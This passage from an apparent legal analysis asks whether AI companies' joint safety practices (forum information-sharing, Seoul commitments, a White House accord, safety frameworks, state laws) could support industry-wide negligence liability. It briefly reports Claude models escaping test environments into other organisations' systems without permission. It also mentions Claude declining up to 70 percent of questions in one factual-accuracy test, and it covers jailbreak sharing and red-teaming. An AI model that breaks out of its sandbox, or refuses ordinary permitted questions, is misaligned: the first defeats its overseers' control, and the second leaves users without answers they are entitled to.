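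About 170 lawsuits followed, according to *Seventh Circuit Confronts Wisconsin’s “Risk-Contribution” Theory* (2021), a note by the law firm Foley & Lardner. The three men's claims went to trial first, as a test for the rest. The appeals court ordered a new trial for two of the three companies and judgment for the third. The trial judge had applied the rule too broadly, according to a summary of the decision on the Illinois State Bar Association's website. He had let the jury hold the companies liable as makers of finished paint containing other companies' pigment, but the state court had extended the rule only to makers of the pigment itself. So even in the state most favourable to plaintiffs who cannot identify the maker, an appeals court required that the companies held liable had made the specific type of product the rule covered.

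### Statutes against collective liability

Some judges who rejected the theory said that legislatures should decide whether to make such a large change. A federal court in Georgia took that view in an asbestos case in 1982. Georgia's legislature has since barred plaintiffs from using market share, enterprise or other industry-wide theories to hold a manufacturer liable for an allegedly defective product (section 51-1-11(d) of the state's code).

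The statutory ban is very clear, but it covers only manufacturers and defective products. A plaintiff who could prove that several companies explicitly agreed to do something wrongful would probably argue that this was ordinary concert of action, which depends on each company's own participation rather than on its membership in an industry.

In 2011, Wisconsin's legislature responded to the lead pigment ruling with a statute that generally requires a plaintiff to prove that the defendant made or sold the specific product that caused the injury. A narrow exception covers products that are chemically and physically identical, but a plaintiff who uses it must sue companies that together made at least 80 percent of the product sold in the state during the relevant period. The three men could use the older rule at their trial because their claims predated the statute.

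Laws on dividing damages may have weakened the theory as much as outright bans. When a state replaces joint and several liability with separate shares, as Hawaii partly did, a plaintiff can no longer collect full damages from any one defendant, which is what makes industry-wide liability so valuable. The burden of proof could still shift to the defendants, but the result would closely resemble market share liability, without the need to show that the product was interchangeable.

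### How much weight the refusals carry

In 1992 the US District Court for the District of Massachusetts wrote that virtually every other court to decide the question had rejected the theory. But many of those were federal courts predicting how a state's courts would rule, and federal courts are reluctant to predict anything new. One rejected the theory in 1983 simply because Louisiana's courts had not addressed it. The First Circuit told Santiago that a plaintiff who chooses a federal court should not expect it to steer state law into "unprecedented configurations". She had opposed sending the question to the state's highest court until after she lost, and the First Circuit then refused to send it.

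The refusals by state supreme courts carry more weight. But the California and Wisconsin cases involved hundreds of makers, and Hawaii's court limited its answers to the facts before it. None of the three courts considered a small industry whose members had explicitly decided together to leave out a precaution that no regulator had addressed. The court in *Santiago* objected to the theory in principle, but it also pointed to doubt about what had made the plaintiff ill. A state court could still accept the theory in a case with better facts.

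### What a claim must show today

No court has set out a complete modern test. The closest is the combined "enterprise liability" test, which the Supreme Court of Hawaii quoted with approval in a Florida appeals court's version. The other decisions add to this, and a careful plaintiff should expect to have to show that:

- state law leaves room for the claim, which it does not in Georgia, and still allows joint and several liability for this kind of injury
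- the type of product certainly or very probably caused the injury, which Santiago could not show
- the plaintiff cannot reasonably identify the maker, as the families in *Hall* could
- the industry was small, with much the same members throughout the period
- nearly all the companies that could have made the product are in court
- the companies settled a safety practice together, preferably through an association to which they had handed some of the work, and did more than copy one another or share test results
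- the decision was theirs, because no regulator had dictated it
- each company was careless, in a similar way and at about the same time
- the joint decision contributed to this particular injury.

Some of these conditions are better established than others. Courts have repeatedly refused claims because the industry was too large or too many makers were missing from the suit. The need to connect the joint decision to the particular injury comes from a ruling on concert of action, but a court would probably not demand less for industry-wide liability, which is a more novel theory. Delegation to an association is the most doubtful condition, since Weinstein never required it.

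## What AI companies decide together about safety

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is the AI industry's nearest equivalent to the explosives makers' association. Its publications at least partly answer most of Judge Weinstein's questions about such a body, including who belongs to it and whether it lobbies. But AI companies also make joint promises outside the forum, adopt similar practices without promising anything to one another, and follow some of the same practices because a statute now requires them to.

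### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its executive director listed the same six companies in testimony to a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

Some important developers were missing from the list, which included neither xAI nor any Chinese company. The technical bar for joining is not especially high. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, and xAI's models probably meet that definition. The forum's *Membership* also lists a proven commitment to safety and a willingness to contribute to the forum's mission as criteria. The forum therefore has some choice about whom it admits, and its members are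 most of the American frontier AI companies, not the whole industry.

The Frontier Model Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for trade associations and chambers of commerce. Its member companies gave it the job of developing best practices, advancing the science of AI safety and setting up channels for sharing information about risks. In 2026 it had workstreams on biology, cybersecurity, nuclear risks, the security of AI systems and safety frameworks. None was devoted to fraud, bad medical advice or harm to children who use chatbots. The victim of a cyberattack on a hospital could therefore point to much more joint activity by AI companies than the victim of an AI-written scam could.

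The Frontier Model Forum's founders wrote in *Our purpose* that they would set up a working group and an executive board to lead the forum, and an advisory board to help guide its priorities. That put the companies in charge, much as members' committees controlled policy at the explosives association. The forum's briefs present a single agreed text and do not record which company argued for what, so an outsider cannot tell whether a recommendation was every member's first choice or the most that the least willing member would accept.

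In early 2025 the Frontier Model Forum issued short briefs on thresholds and on reporting the results of biological safety tests. Later that year it published a series of longer technical reports on putting safety frameworks into practice, which covered testing models for dangerous capabilities, setting risk thresholds, choosing safeguards and using outside assessors. The briefs and reports describe options and emerging practice, but they do not set a single level of danger at which every member must hold back a model.

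The forum apparently cannot make its members follow this advice. It has published no rule that lets it inspect a member, fine it or block a release. It could presumably expel a company, which might embarrass the company, but ignoring a technical report would not break any of the forum's published rules.

### The agreement on sharing information

The forum's most concrete joint act is an agreement that all its members signed in March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it took the companies' experts and lawyers about a year to define what the companies could share and to arrange legal protections. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

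- **Vulnerabilities.** These are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its developer tried to prevent.
- **Threats.** These include people who may be trying to break into or manipulate a model, and the methods they use.
- **Capabilities of concern.** Examples are helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon, carrying out cyberattacks and acting autonomously.

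Members decide for themselves what to share, but the agreement restricts how the companies that receive information can use it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all limited to safety and security, including improving safeguards, designing red-teaming exercises and planning for incidents. A company that used a rival's report to help sell its own products would presumably be in breach. But no published term requires a member to fix a problem it has learned of, so a company could apparently read about a jailbreak and do nothing without breaching the agreement.

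By February 2026, members of the Frontier Model Forum had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The forum says the exchange has made members' models safer but gives no examples or figures, so it is hard to judge how much it has helped. The forum also planned to let other frontier AI companies take part.

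The explosives association collected reports of actual injuries, while the forum's three categories concern what models can do and how people might misuse them. A member could use the channel to warn others about an injury but does not have to. The May 2026 brief treats incident reporting as a separate activity, in which a company notifies a government body after a defined event. It recommends voluntary sharing for near misses and other early warnings not serious enough for a formal report.

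In one project, competing companies worked together on how a model should answer dangerous questions, which comes close to a joint decision about how the product behaves. The forum used the agreement to develop resources on "dual-use" prompts, which are questions that either a biology student or someone planning a poisoning might ask. The resources include sets of test questions and documents on emerging practice for models' outputs. The documents were not public when the forum described them, so it is unclear how specific they are or whether each member follows them.

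Meserole told Congress that the forum has a policy against lobbying and that he would not advocate specific measures. He then listed several priorities for policymakers, including building on existing information channels instead of creating new ones, and clarifying what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. The forum had also responded in March 2025 to the government's request for comments on its AI Action Plan. In the May 2026 brief, it recommended that governments define reportable incidents precisely, with input from the companies that would have to report them, and that joining a sharing scheme not create a duty to report to a regulator.

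This advice is a shared position on how the government should treat six competitors, issued through a body they support. Much of it is sensible, and it may not be lobbying in the legal sense, but Weinstein's list was broad enough to include it.

### The White House accord and a planned standards body

A partly different group of companies made a joint promise on September 29, 2026. The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explained, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

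1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment in training and in use, and keep it from hacking other systems
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that does the same
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Anthropic had already reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents.

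The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, pointed out that the companies already did several of the things they agreed to, so the accord probably changed less than the ceremony suggested. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start".

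The accord's signatories stated that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". But they also agreed to meet regularly to work out updated safety standards and best practices, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). If those meetings produce a standard for testing or release, it will be a joint product, unlike the accord's general promises.

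Only four companies, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, had both signed the accord and joined the forum as of mid-2026. Amazon and Microsoft were forum members but had not signed the accord, while xAI and Nvidia had signed it but were not members. Nvidia is an unusual signatory because it is mainly known for selling the chips that other companies use to train their models.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have meanwhile been planning a more powerful body. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed an organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). FINRA is a private body that regulates American brokers. Most firms that sell securities to the public must join it, and it can fine or expel them.

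Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a safety group tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration.

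The plans cover outside testing before release, rules for reporting incidents, and accreditation for auditors. The body would also specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises. According to 李's Chinese summary of the same reporting, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the founders had not settled who could join or whether the body would test models itself. They did not expect its first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open-weight models.

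The companies had not said what would happen to a member that broke the rules. This is the most important gap, because FINRA's power over brokers comes from federal law, while a private AI body would have only the powers its members gave it by contract. If they agreed to obey its testing standards, they would be making a commitment that the Frontier Model Forum has apparently never asked of them.

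### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments have more signatories than any other joint promise by AI companies. Sixteen companies signed them in May 2024 at an AI summit that Britain and South Korea held in Seoul, and four more joined later. The 20 include all six members of the forum, as well as xAI, Nvidia, Mistral of France, Samsung and three Chinese developers (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI).

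Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable unless the company reduced them, and explain what the company would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy the model. The signatories also promised to red-team their models, work towards sharing information and invest in security.

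The text sets almost no numbers and leaves the companies to decide which dangerous capabilities to test for, how long to test and how much risk is too much. The twenty companies that agreed to have a policy therefore each wrote their own. The text also has no enforcement mechanism.

The signatories' record is mixed. In the December 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks: the forum's six members, xAI, Nvidia, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver. Eight signatories, including all three from China, were not on the list ten months after the deadline. xAI released a draft on time and promised a final version within three months, but took about six.

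A company that publishes a framework may not keep the rest of the promise. In August 2025, *Time* reported that 60 British members of parliament had accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March without full details of its safety tests. Google said it was honouring its commitments and published the details later. The dispute was partly about whether an "experimental" release counted, which is unclear from the commitments.

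### How similar the safety frameworks are

METR found that most of the frameworks share the same basic parts. The company names capabilities that could lead to severe harm, tests for them, and promises stronger safeguards if a model has them. The safeguards protect the trained model from theft and the public from misuse. Most frameworks also describe when the company would stop deploying or developing a model, who inside the company is accountable, and how it can change the policy.

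The details differ considerably. Companies often revise these documents, so any comparison has to specify versions. The table covers Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.0, February 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3, September 2025) and Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (version 1.1, February 2025).

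| Company | Main severe risks | Response to the most dangerous models | Effect of competitors' conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by the AI itself, automated research | No automatic pause, but a possible delay if Anthropic leads the field and sees a significant risk of catastrophe | Separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry |
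| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Adequate safeguards during development as well as before release | OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | A documented safety case before release | Google's adoption of some safeguards may depend on whether others adopt them |
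| Meta | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Meta stops development | Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so what rivals already offer can matter |

All four companies worry about biological and chemical weapons, but only Google's list of risks includes harmful manipulation. Meta promised to stop developing a model in its most dangerous category. By 2026, Anthropic had dropped an earlier promise to pause training whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. That change is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks the company cannot keep below its threshold, although a company that sets its own threshold has some room to argue that it has kept the promise.

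The last column is the most relevant to collective liability because each company's precautions depend partly on what the others do. OpenAI's clause has conditions, including that the company would publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Even so, if one company releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, the others may lower theirs without discussing it.

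The companies also have no common pass mark. xAI's framework of August 2025 contained some numbers, such as a target of answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries in a safety test. Most other companies rely more on the judgement of staff and committees, who consider many tests together. Two companies could therefore follow very similar procedures and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

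### Red-teaming norms

Red-teaming is older and more widespread than the frameworks. In July 2023, the six companies that now belong to the forum, along with Inflection, promised the White House that they would have people inside and outside the company attack their models before release.

The Seoul signatories repeated the promise in 2024. Neither text sets a minimum number of testers, a minimum testing period or a test result that would prevent release.

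The forum has worked on a shared vocabulary for safety. One of its first publications, in 2023, offered a common definition of red-teaming, because companies had been using the word for quite different exercises. In November 2026 it proposed a common scale for grading jailbreaks by how much capability they give an attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compared the scale to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use for software flaws.

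A shared severity scale makes it easier for companies to warn each other and for outsiders to ask why a company didn't fix a serious flaw. But companies can agree that a jailbreak is severe without agreeing on how quickly to fix it or whether to withdraw the model.

### Direct cooperation and decisions made alone

Companies sometimes cooperate outside the forum. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude models to help simulated users with harmful requests, while OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's models overall. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered more often but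 made more mistakes.

The exercise gave each company evidence about a competitor's product that it would not normally have. The results showed real differences in how the two companies balanced caution against usefulness. The exercise did not commit either company to changing a model.

The same two companies went further on December 5, 2026, in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each had separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, and they are withholding their methods and the names of the affected algorithms. Each also brought forward its own move to newer cryptographic standards to the first half of 2027. The two direct competitors coordinated what to disclose on a matter of public safety, but the statement included no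 agreement about what safeguards to build into their models.

Companies have made other important decisions on their own. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. No agreement required this, and Anthropic did not make it conditional on its competitors doing the same.

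The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. If that is roughly right, it helps explain why companies that want to slow down want their competitors to slow down too. But a unilateral delay is evidence that a company can take a precaution without waiting for the rest of the industry.

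### What the law now requires

Laws now require some of these practices, mainly for models trained with very large amounts of computation. The threshold is 10^25 arithmetic operations in the European Union and 10^26 in California and New York, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and publish information about their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

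SB 53 lets a company choose its own thresholds, but the company can now be penalized for failing to keep commitments in its framework that were once only public promises. The company must also describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". The forum's technical reports are an obvious place to look for such a consensus, so its recommendations may acquire some legal importance even though the forum cannot enforce them.

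New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state later amended it to resemble California's law more closely. The act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and will require large developers to publish and follow a framework and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Under the European Union's AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk must evaluate those models, including by adversarial testing, a form of red-teaming. They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft.

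A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires a framework, a report on each covered model and, in many cases, independent evaluation. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, but it must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

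### Which practices bind the companies

The table sorts the practices by what would happen to a company that abandoned them. It lists the Seoul commitments and the White House accord with the recommendations because neither contains any means of enforcement, although the companies did make promises in both.

| Category | Practices | Consequence of abandoning them |
|---|---|---|
| Binding agreement | Limits on how forum members may use the information they receive | Probably a breach of the sharing agreement |
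| Recommendation or unenforced promise | The forum's technical reports and jailbreak scale, the Seoul commitments, the White House accord | Criticism, and possibly loss of standing with other companies or the government |
| Parallel practice | Similar choices of risks to test for, outside red-teaming beyond what the law requires, allowances for competitors' conduct | None, unless the company's own framework promises the practice and the law enforces it |
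| Legal duty | Publishing and following a framework in California, adversarial testing in the EU, reporting serious incidents in both | Fines or other action by a regulator |

The cross-evaluation and the cryptography statement were joint acts, but neither set an ongoing rule about how to build or release a model. Anthropic's training delay fits none of the categories because it was one company's decision.

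A practice can also move between categories. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. In May 2024, companies made a joint promise in Seoul about such frameworks, and in January 2026 California began requiring them of large developers. A lawsuit over a decision that several companies made in 2024 would therefore involve a promise, but if they made the same decision in 2026, a statute may apply.

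## Whether shared AI safety practices amount to joint control of risk

No court appears to have ruled on whether AI companies can be liable as a group for a risk that they control together. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* lists about a dozen lawsuits over harm from general-purpose models. Each is against the company whose model allegedly caused the harm, and at least one is also against a business partner. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida held in 2025 that a chatbot was a product for product liability purposes, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The plaintiffs in these cases did not need industry-wide liability, because they knew whose model was involved.

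Any account of how the theory would apply to AI is therefore a prediction. A court willing to use the theory would still have to find that each company had breached a duty of care, that the companies were jointly aware of the risk and could jointly reduce it, and that they had an agreement or at least a common standard.

### A breach that every company shares

A shared practice that meets the standard of reasonable care creates no liability for negligence, however closely the companies coordinated it. If six companies agree to test every new model for two months, and two months is long enough, an injured person has no negligence claim against any of them.

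Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, writes that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. It covers how a company trains, stores and releases a model, and how it uses a model it never sells. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that failure to follow an industry's safety standards is usually strong evidence of negligence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards therefore already have legal force. Its example is the risk management framework of the US standards agency, NIST, which no general statute makes compulsory. "Legal force" is a little strong, because a jury may weigh this evidence and reject it, but a company that ignored the framework would have to explain why.

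These arguments mostly help a plaintiff suing a company that does less than its competitors. But if she relies on industry-wide liability, the companies may all have followed a standard that was too low. She then needs the rule from *The T.J. Hooper*, which Kierans and colleagues also cite, that a whole trade can be careless.

Scholars disagree about how readily a court would find the whole AI industry careless. Weil, a law professor, is sceptical in *Your AI Breaks It?* Before GPT-5 came out, Weil predicted that OpenAI would probably not be liable if it did the standard fine-tuning, red-teaming and evaluations and someone then jailbroke the model to run a huge internet scam. The company would probably escape liability even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. When a driver hits someone, courts ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip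 was worth the risk. Weil expects them to treat the decision to release a model the same way, and therefore favours strict liability.

Ramakrishnan replies that courts can find it negligent to go ahead with something that nobody can make reasonably safe. In a 2014 case, Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. On this view, an AI company that defended a release by saying it had no way to prevent its model's dangerous behaviour would expose itself to punitive damages.

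Ramakrishnan seems to have the better account of the law. But a jury is unlikely to decide that six companies should never have released models that so many people find useful, so a plaintiff suing the industry would do better to name one affordable precaution that none of the companies took.

The complaints so far allege failings particular to one company. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after talking to ChatGPT, allege that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day and squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. OpenAI answered that its testing was thorough and "state-of-the-art". The allegation would help a claim against OpenAI alone but hurt a claim of joint control, because a company that cuts its testing to beat a competitor is not jointly setting the level of risk with that competitor.

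Ramakrishnan also proposes that juries be allowed to infer negligence when a model behaves egregiously, such as by encouraging a child to commit suicide. This would make it easier to prove a breach by the company that made the model, but it would not help much against a group of companies, because one model's behaviour is not evidence that the makers of five other models were careless.

Negligence law imposes a duty to avoid causing purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances, so the victim of an AI-written scam may have no claim against any developer. Ramakrishnan would extend this duty, partly because of the companies' public safety commitments. The American and British governments sought those commitments partly to protect potential victims, and may have held back from regulating because of them. If a court accepted this argument, every company that signed a joint promise might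 owe the public a similar duty. But each would owe it only for its own models, so a joint promise would not by itself give the companies joint control.

### Shared knowledge of the danger

AI companies come closest to meeting the joint awareness part of the test, at least for some dangers. Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange jailbreaks and reports of threats, much as the explosives makers pooled accident reports. The victim of a cyberattack might be able to show that all six members had received a warning about the same weakness.

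For other harms, such as those to children who use chatbots, the companies' knowledge is mostly separate. Each company has probably learned of the danger from its own users, the news and the lawsuits, and learning from the same public sources does not amount to pooling knowledge.

The shared knowledge also has to be specific enough to act on. To establish a duty of care, Weinstein required only that a maker could foresee the general type of harm, and AI companies have admitted foreseeing harm in those general terms. As Weil points out, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Companies can learn what to fix from a report that a certain way of splitting up a request gets past every member's filters, but not from a statement that broad.

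Members choose what to share, so four of them may know of a weakness that the other two do not, and only those four would then be jointly aware of it. Two of the courts in the DES drug cases also recognised that companies can share information without making decisions together. A member that reads a warning and ignores it may face an ordinary negligence claim, but the other members took no part in that decision.

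### Whether the group could have reduced the risk

A warning on a Hercules blasting cap could protect the child who found it, whatever Du Pont printed on its own caps. Some AI safeguards work the same way. If a company trains its chatbot to respond better to suicidal users, those users are safer even if no competitor does the same. Each company can reduce that risk alone, so the companies' joint capacity to reduce it adds little to the plaintiff's case.

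Deliberate misuse is different because a criminal blocked by one company can try another. In a hypothetical example, six companies have equal market shares, and criminals using their models do $400 million of harm a year. A new check that links suspicious requests from different accounts would stop a quarter of these attacks and cost each company $10 million a year.

| Who adopts the check | What blocked criminals do | Yearly cost | Harm prevented |
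|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Give up | $10 million | About $17 million |
| One company | Three in four switch to another of the six | $10 million | About $4 million |
| All six | Give up | $60 million | $100 million |
| All six | Three in four switch to a model from outside the group | $60 million | $25 million |

In the second row, a company acting alone would spend more than twice as much as it saved the public, so its decision not to adopt the check looks reasonable. But in the third row, the six companies together would prevent $100 million of harm for $60 million, so the group's failure to adopt the check looks careless.

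This is a serious problem for the plaintiff, because Weinstein required a breach by every company and did not consider a case in which each acts reasonably but the group does not. The plaintiff could argue that each company's breach was taking part in a joint decision against the check, but this works only if there was such a decision. If the companies followed a common custom instead, each can argue that acting alone would have achieved almost nothing. The industry-wide standard may therefore fail in cases of deliberate misuse, even in a court that accepts it as a form of joint control.

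A real jury would be less exact. Ramakrishnan notes that jurors usually receive broad instructions about what a reasonably careful person would do, and some would be unsympathetic to a company that argued the criminals would have gone elsewhere. Still, Weinstein's comparison to a polluted river fits AI misuse better than it fit blasting caps, because judging the precaution well requires looking at the whole group.

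The last row favors the defendants. If criminals can turn to an open-weight model or a foreign developer's model that is nearly as good, the defendants could not have reduced the harm by much even by acting together. Companies outside the forum are therefore relevant to the group's joint capacity to reduce harm, as well as to who made the model.

### Agreements, imitation and custom

The companies' explicit agreements mostly cover sharing information and having a safety framework, not how safe a model must be. The forum's work on how models should answer dangerous scientific questions comes closer to setting such a standard, but it may not bind any member.

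The closest allegation to joint control in the lawsuits involves only two companies, Microsoft and OpenAI. It appears in a suit filed in California in December 2025, which blames ChatGPT for reinforcing the delusions of a man who killed his mother. According to Ramakrishnan, the complaint alleges that Microsoft approved the release of GPT-4o through a safety board it shared with OpenAI, although it knew that the testing had been cut short. If that is true, the board could approve a particular model, a power the forum apparently lacks. The case resembles that of the California lender that shared control of a housing development. The plaintiff does not need the burden of proof to shift, because everyone knows which model was involved.

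A tacit agreement would be harder to prove. A plaintiff could point to the allowances for competitors' conduct in OpenAI's and Google's frameworks, and argue that companies which watch each other this closely will settle at a common level of risk without discussing it. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a similar "contagion effect", in which one company's irresponsible practices weaken the others' incentives to be careful. But this can happen without an agreement, because each company has its own commercial reason not to fall behind, and since *Twombly* a federal complaint must allege facts that independent choice does not easily explain.

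The remaining possible basis for joint control is custom. Nearly all the large developers red-team their models, but a plaintiff relying on custom would have to find a specific safeguard that they all omitted at about the same time. This is difficult because their safety frameworks differ. The four companies with frameworks have no common pass mark and respond differently to the most dangerous models, so their frameworks do not amount to a single standard of safety.

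### A committee rejects a safeguard

Suppose the same six companies belong to a forum, and each has a representative on its misuse committee. In March the committee discusses the check that links suspicious accounts. It concludes that the check is impractical and recommends against it, and the minutes record this. No member adopts the check. In October a criminal uses an AI model to write software that shuts down a hospital's computers. Because the staff cannot see a patient's allergies, they give her a drug she is allergic to. She is permanently injured, and her damages are $12 million.

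Assume investigators can show that the model came from one of the six companies, but not which one. Assume too that the state accepts both industry-wide liability and joint and several liability, and that few criminals would have switched to models from outside the group.

The minutes are strong evidence of joint awareness, since the committee would not have discussed the check unless its members knew its purpose. Based on the figures above, the six also had the joint capacity to reduce the harm.

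Breach depends on why the committee thought the check impractical. If it had run a trial and found that the check locked thousands of innocent users out of their accounts, the decision may have been reasonable, in which case the claim fails against everyone. If it spent ten minutes on the question and nobody estimated the burden, calling the check impractical will not persuade a jury. Kierans and colleagues want AI companies to document such trade-offs and the reasons for them. They warn against what researchers called "strategic overlooking" in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster. Committee minutes that gave good reasons for the decision would be the companies' best evidence.

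A member might say that it relied on the committee. Weinstein quotes factors that bear on whether a company may rely on someone else to guard against a danger, including the other's competence, the seriousness of the danger and how easily the company could have taken the precaution itself. Each member could have built the check for $10 million a year, so relying on a brief discussion would be hard to defend.

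The recommendation is not quite an agreement, because nobody promised to follow it. But the patient can name a meeting, a date and the people who attended, which the *Twombly* plaintiffs could not. If no member adopted the check afterwards, a jury could reasonably infer an understanding among them. Her case would be much stronger if one company had budgeted for the check in February and dropped it after the meeting.

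She must also connect the missing check to this attack. The check would have stopped only a quarter of attacks, so on those figures alone it probably would not have stopped this one. Some courts require less proof of causation. Ramakrishnan cites *Zuchowicz*, a federal appeals decision in which Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may find that the act caused it. A stricter court would require evidence about this criminal, such as a confession that he had spread the work over several accounts.

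On these facts the patient would probably get past a motion to dismiss, and she could win at trial if the committee had no good reason for its view. Each company would then have to prove that the model was not its own. If two did so from their records, each of the other four would be liable for the whole $12 million, though they would pay $3 million apiece if they divided it equally and all could pay. If the jury found an explicit agreement, the two that cleared themselves might also have to pay, because joining the agreement had helped cause the harm.

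### What changes if one fact changes

**The forum only publishes a minimum.** Suppose the committee never rejects the linking check. It recommends that every member monitor individual accounts and says that members may do more. All six do only the recommended monitoring.

The patient's claim is now much weaker. An agreement to leave out a precaution makes the harm more likely, because it can stop a company that would otherwise have taken the precaution. The agreement here set a minimum, so it could only stop companies from doing less. Without it, some of the six might not have monitored accounts at all, and it did not prevent any of them from also linking accounts. Each company that did only the minimum may have been negligent, but that was its own decision and the forum did not control it.

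Even a standard labelled a "minimum" would really be a maximum if members had privately agreed not to exceed it, or if the forum criticised those that did. A company that had been doing more might also cut back once it could point to a published standard that required less. If several companies did so after discussing it, the patient could argue that the minimum had lowered the level of safety.

**One member adopts the check.** If one company ignores the recommendation in the original minutes and adopts the check in May, that is excellent evidence that the check was practical, and therefore that the other five were negligent. It also suggests that the members were free to decide for themselves, which makes an agreement harder to prove.

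The adopter creates a further problem for the patient because, although it was careful, the criminal may have got past its check and used its model. Alternative liability does not apply when a possible source of the harm was not at fault, which is why the man injured by the fencing saber could not rely on it. Under Weinstein's more generous approach, the patient need only show that one of the five careless companies more likely than not supplied the model. If all six companies had equal market shares, the probability would be about five in six. If the adopter had 60 percent of the market, the patient would probably lose, so a large careful company can protect its careless competitors from a joint claim.

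**A statute sets the standard.** If the statute forbids companies to link accounts, perhaps to protect privacy, the six did nothing wrong by obeying it. If it prescribes exactly how they must monitor users and allows no alternative, the legislature, not the companies, controls the risk, which was part of Mosk's reasoning in *Sindell*.

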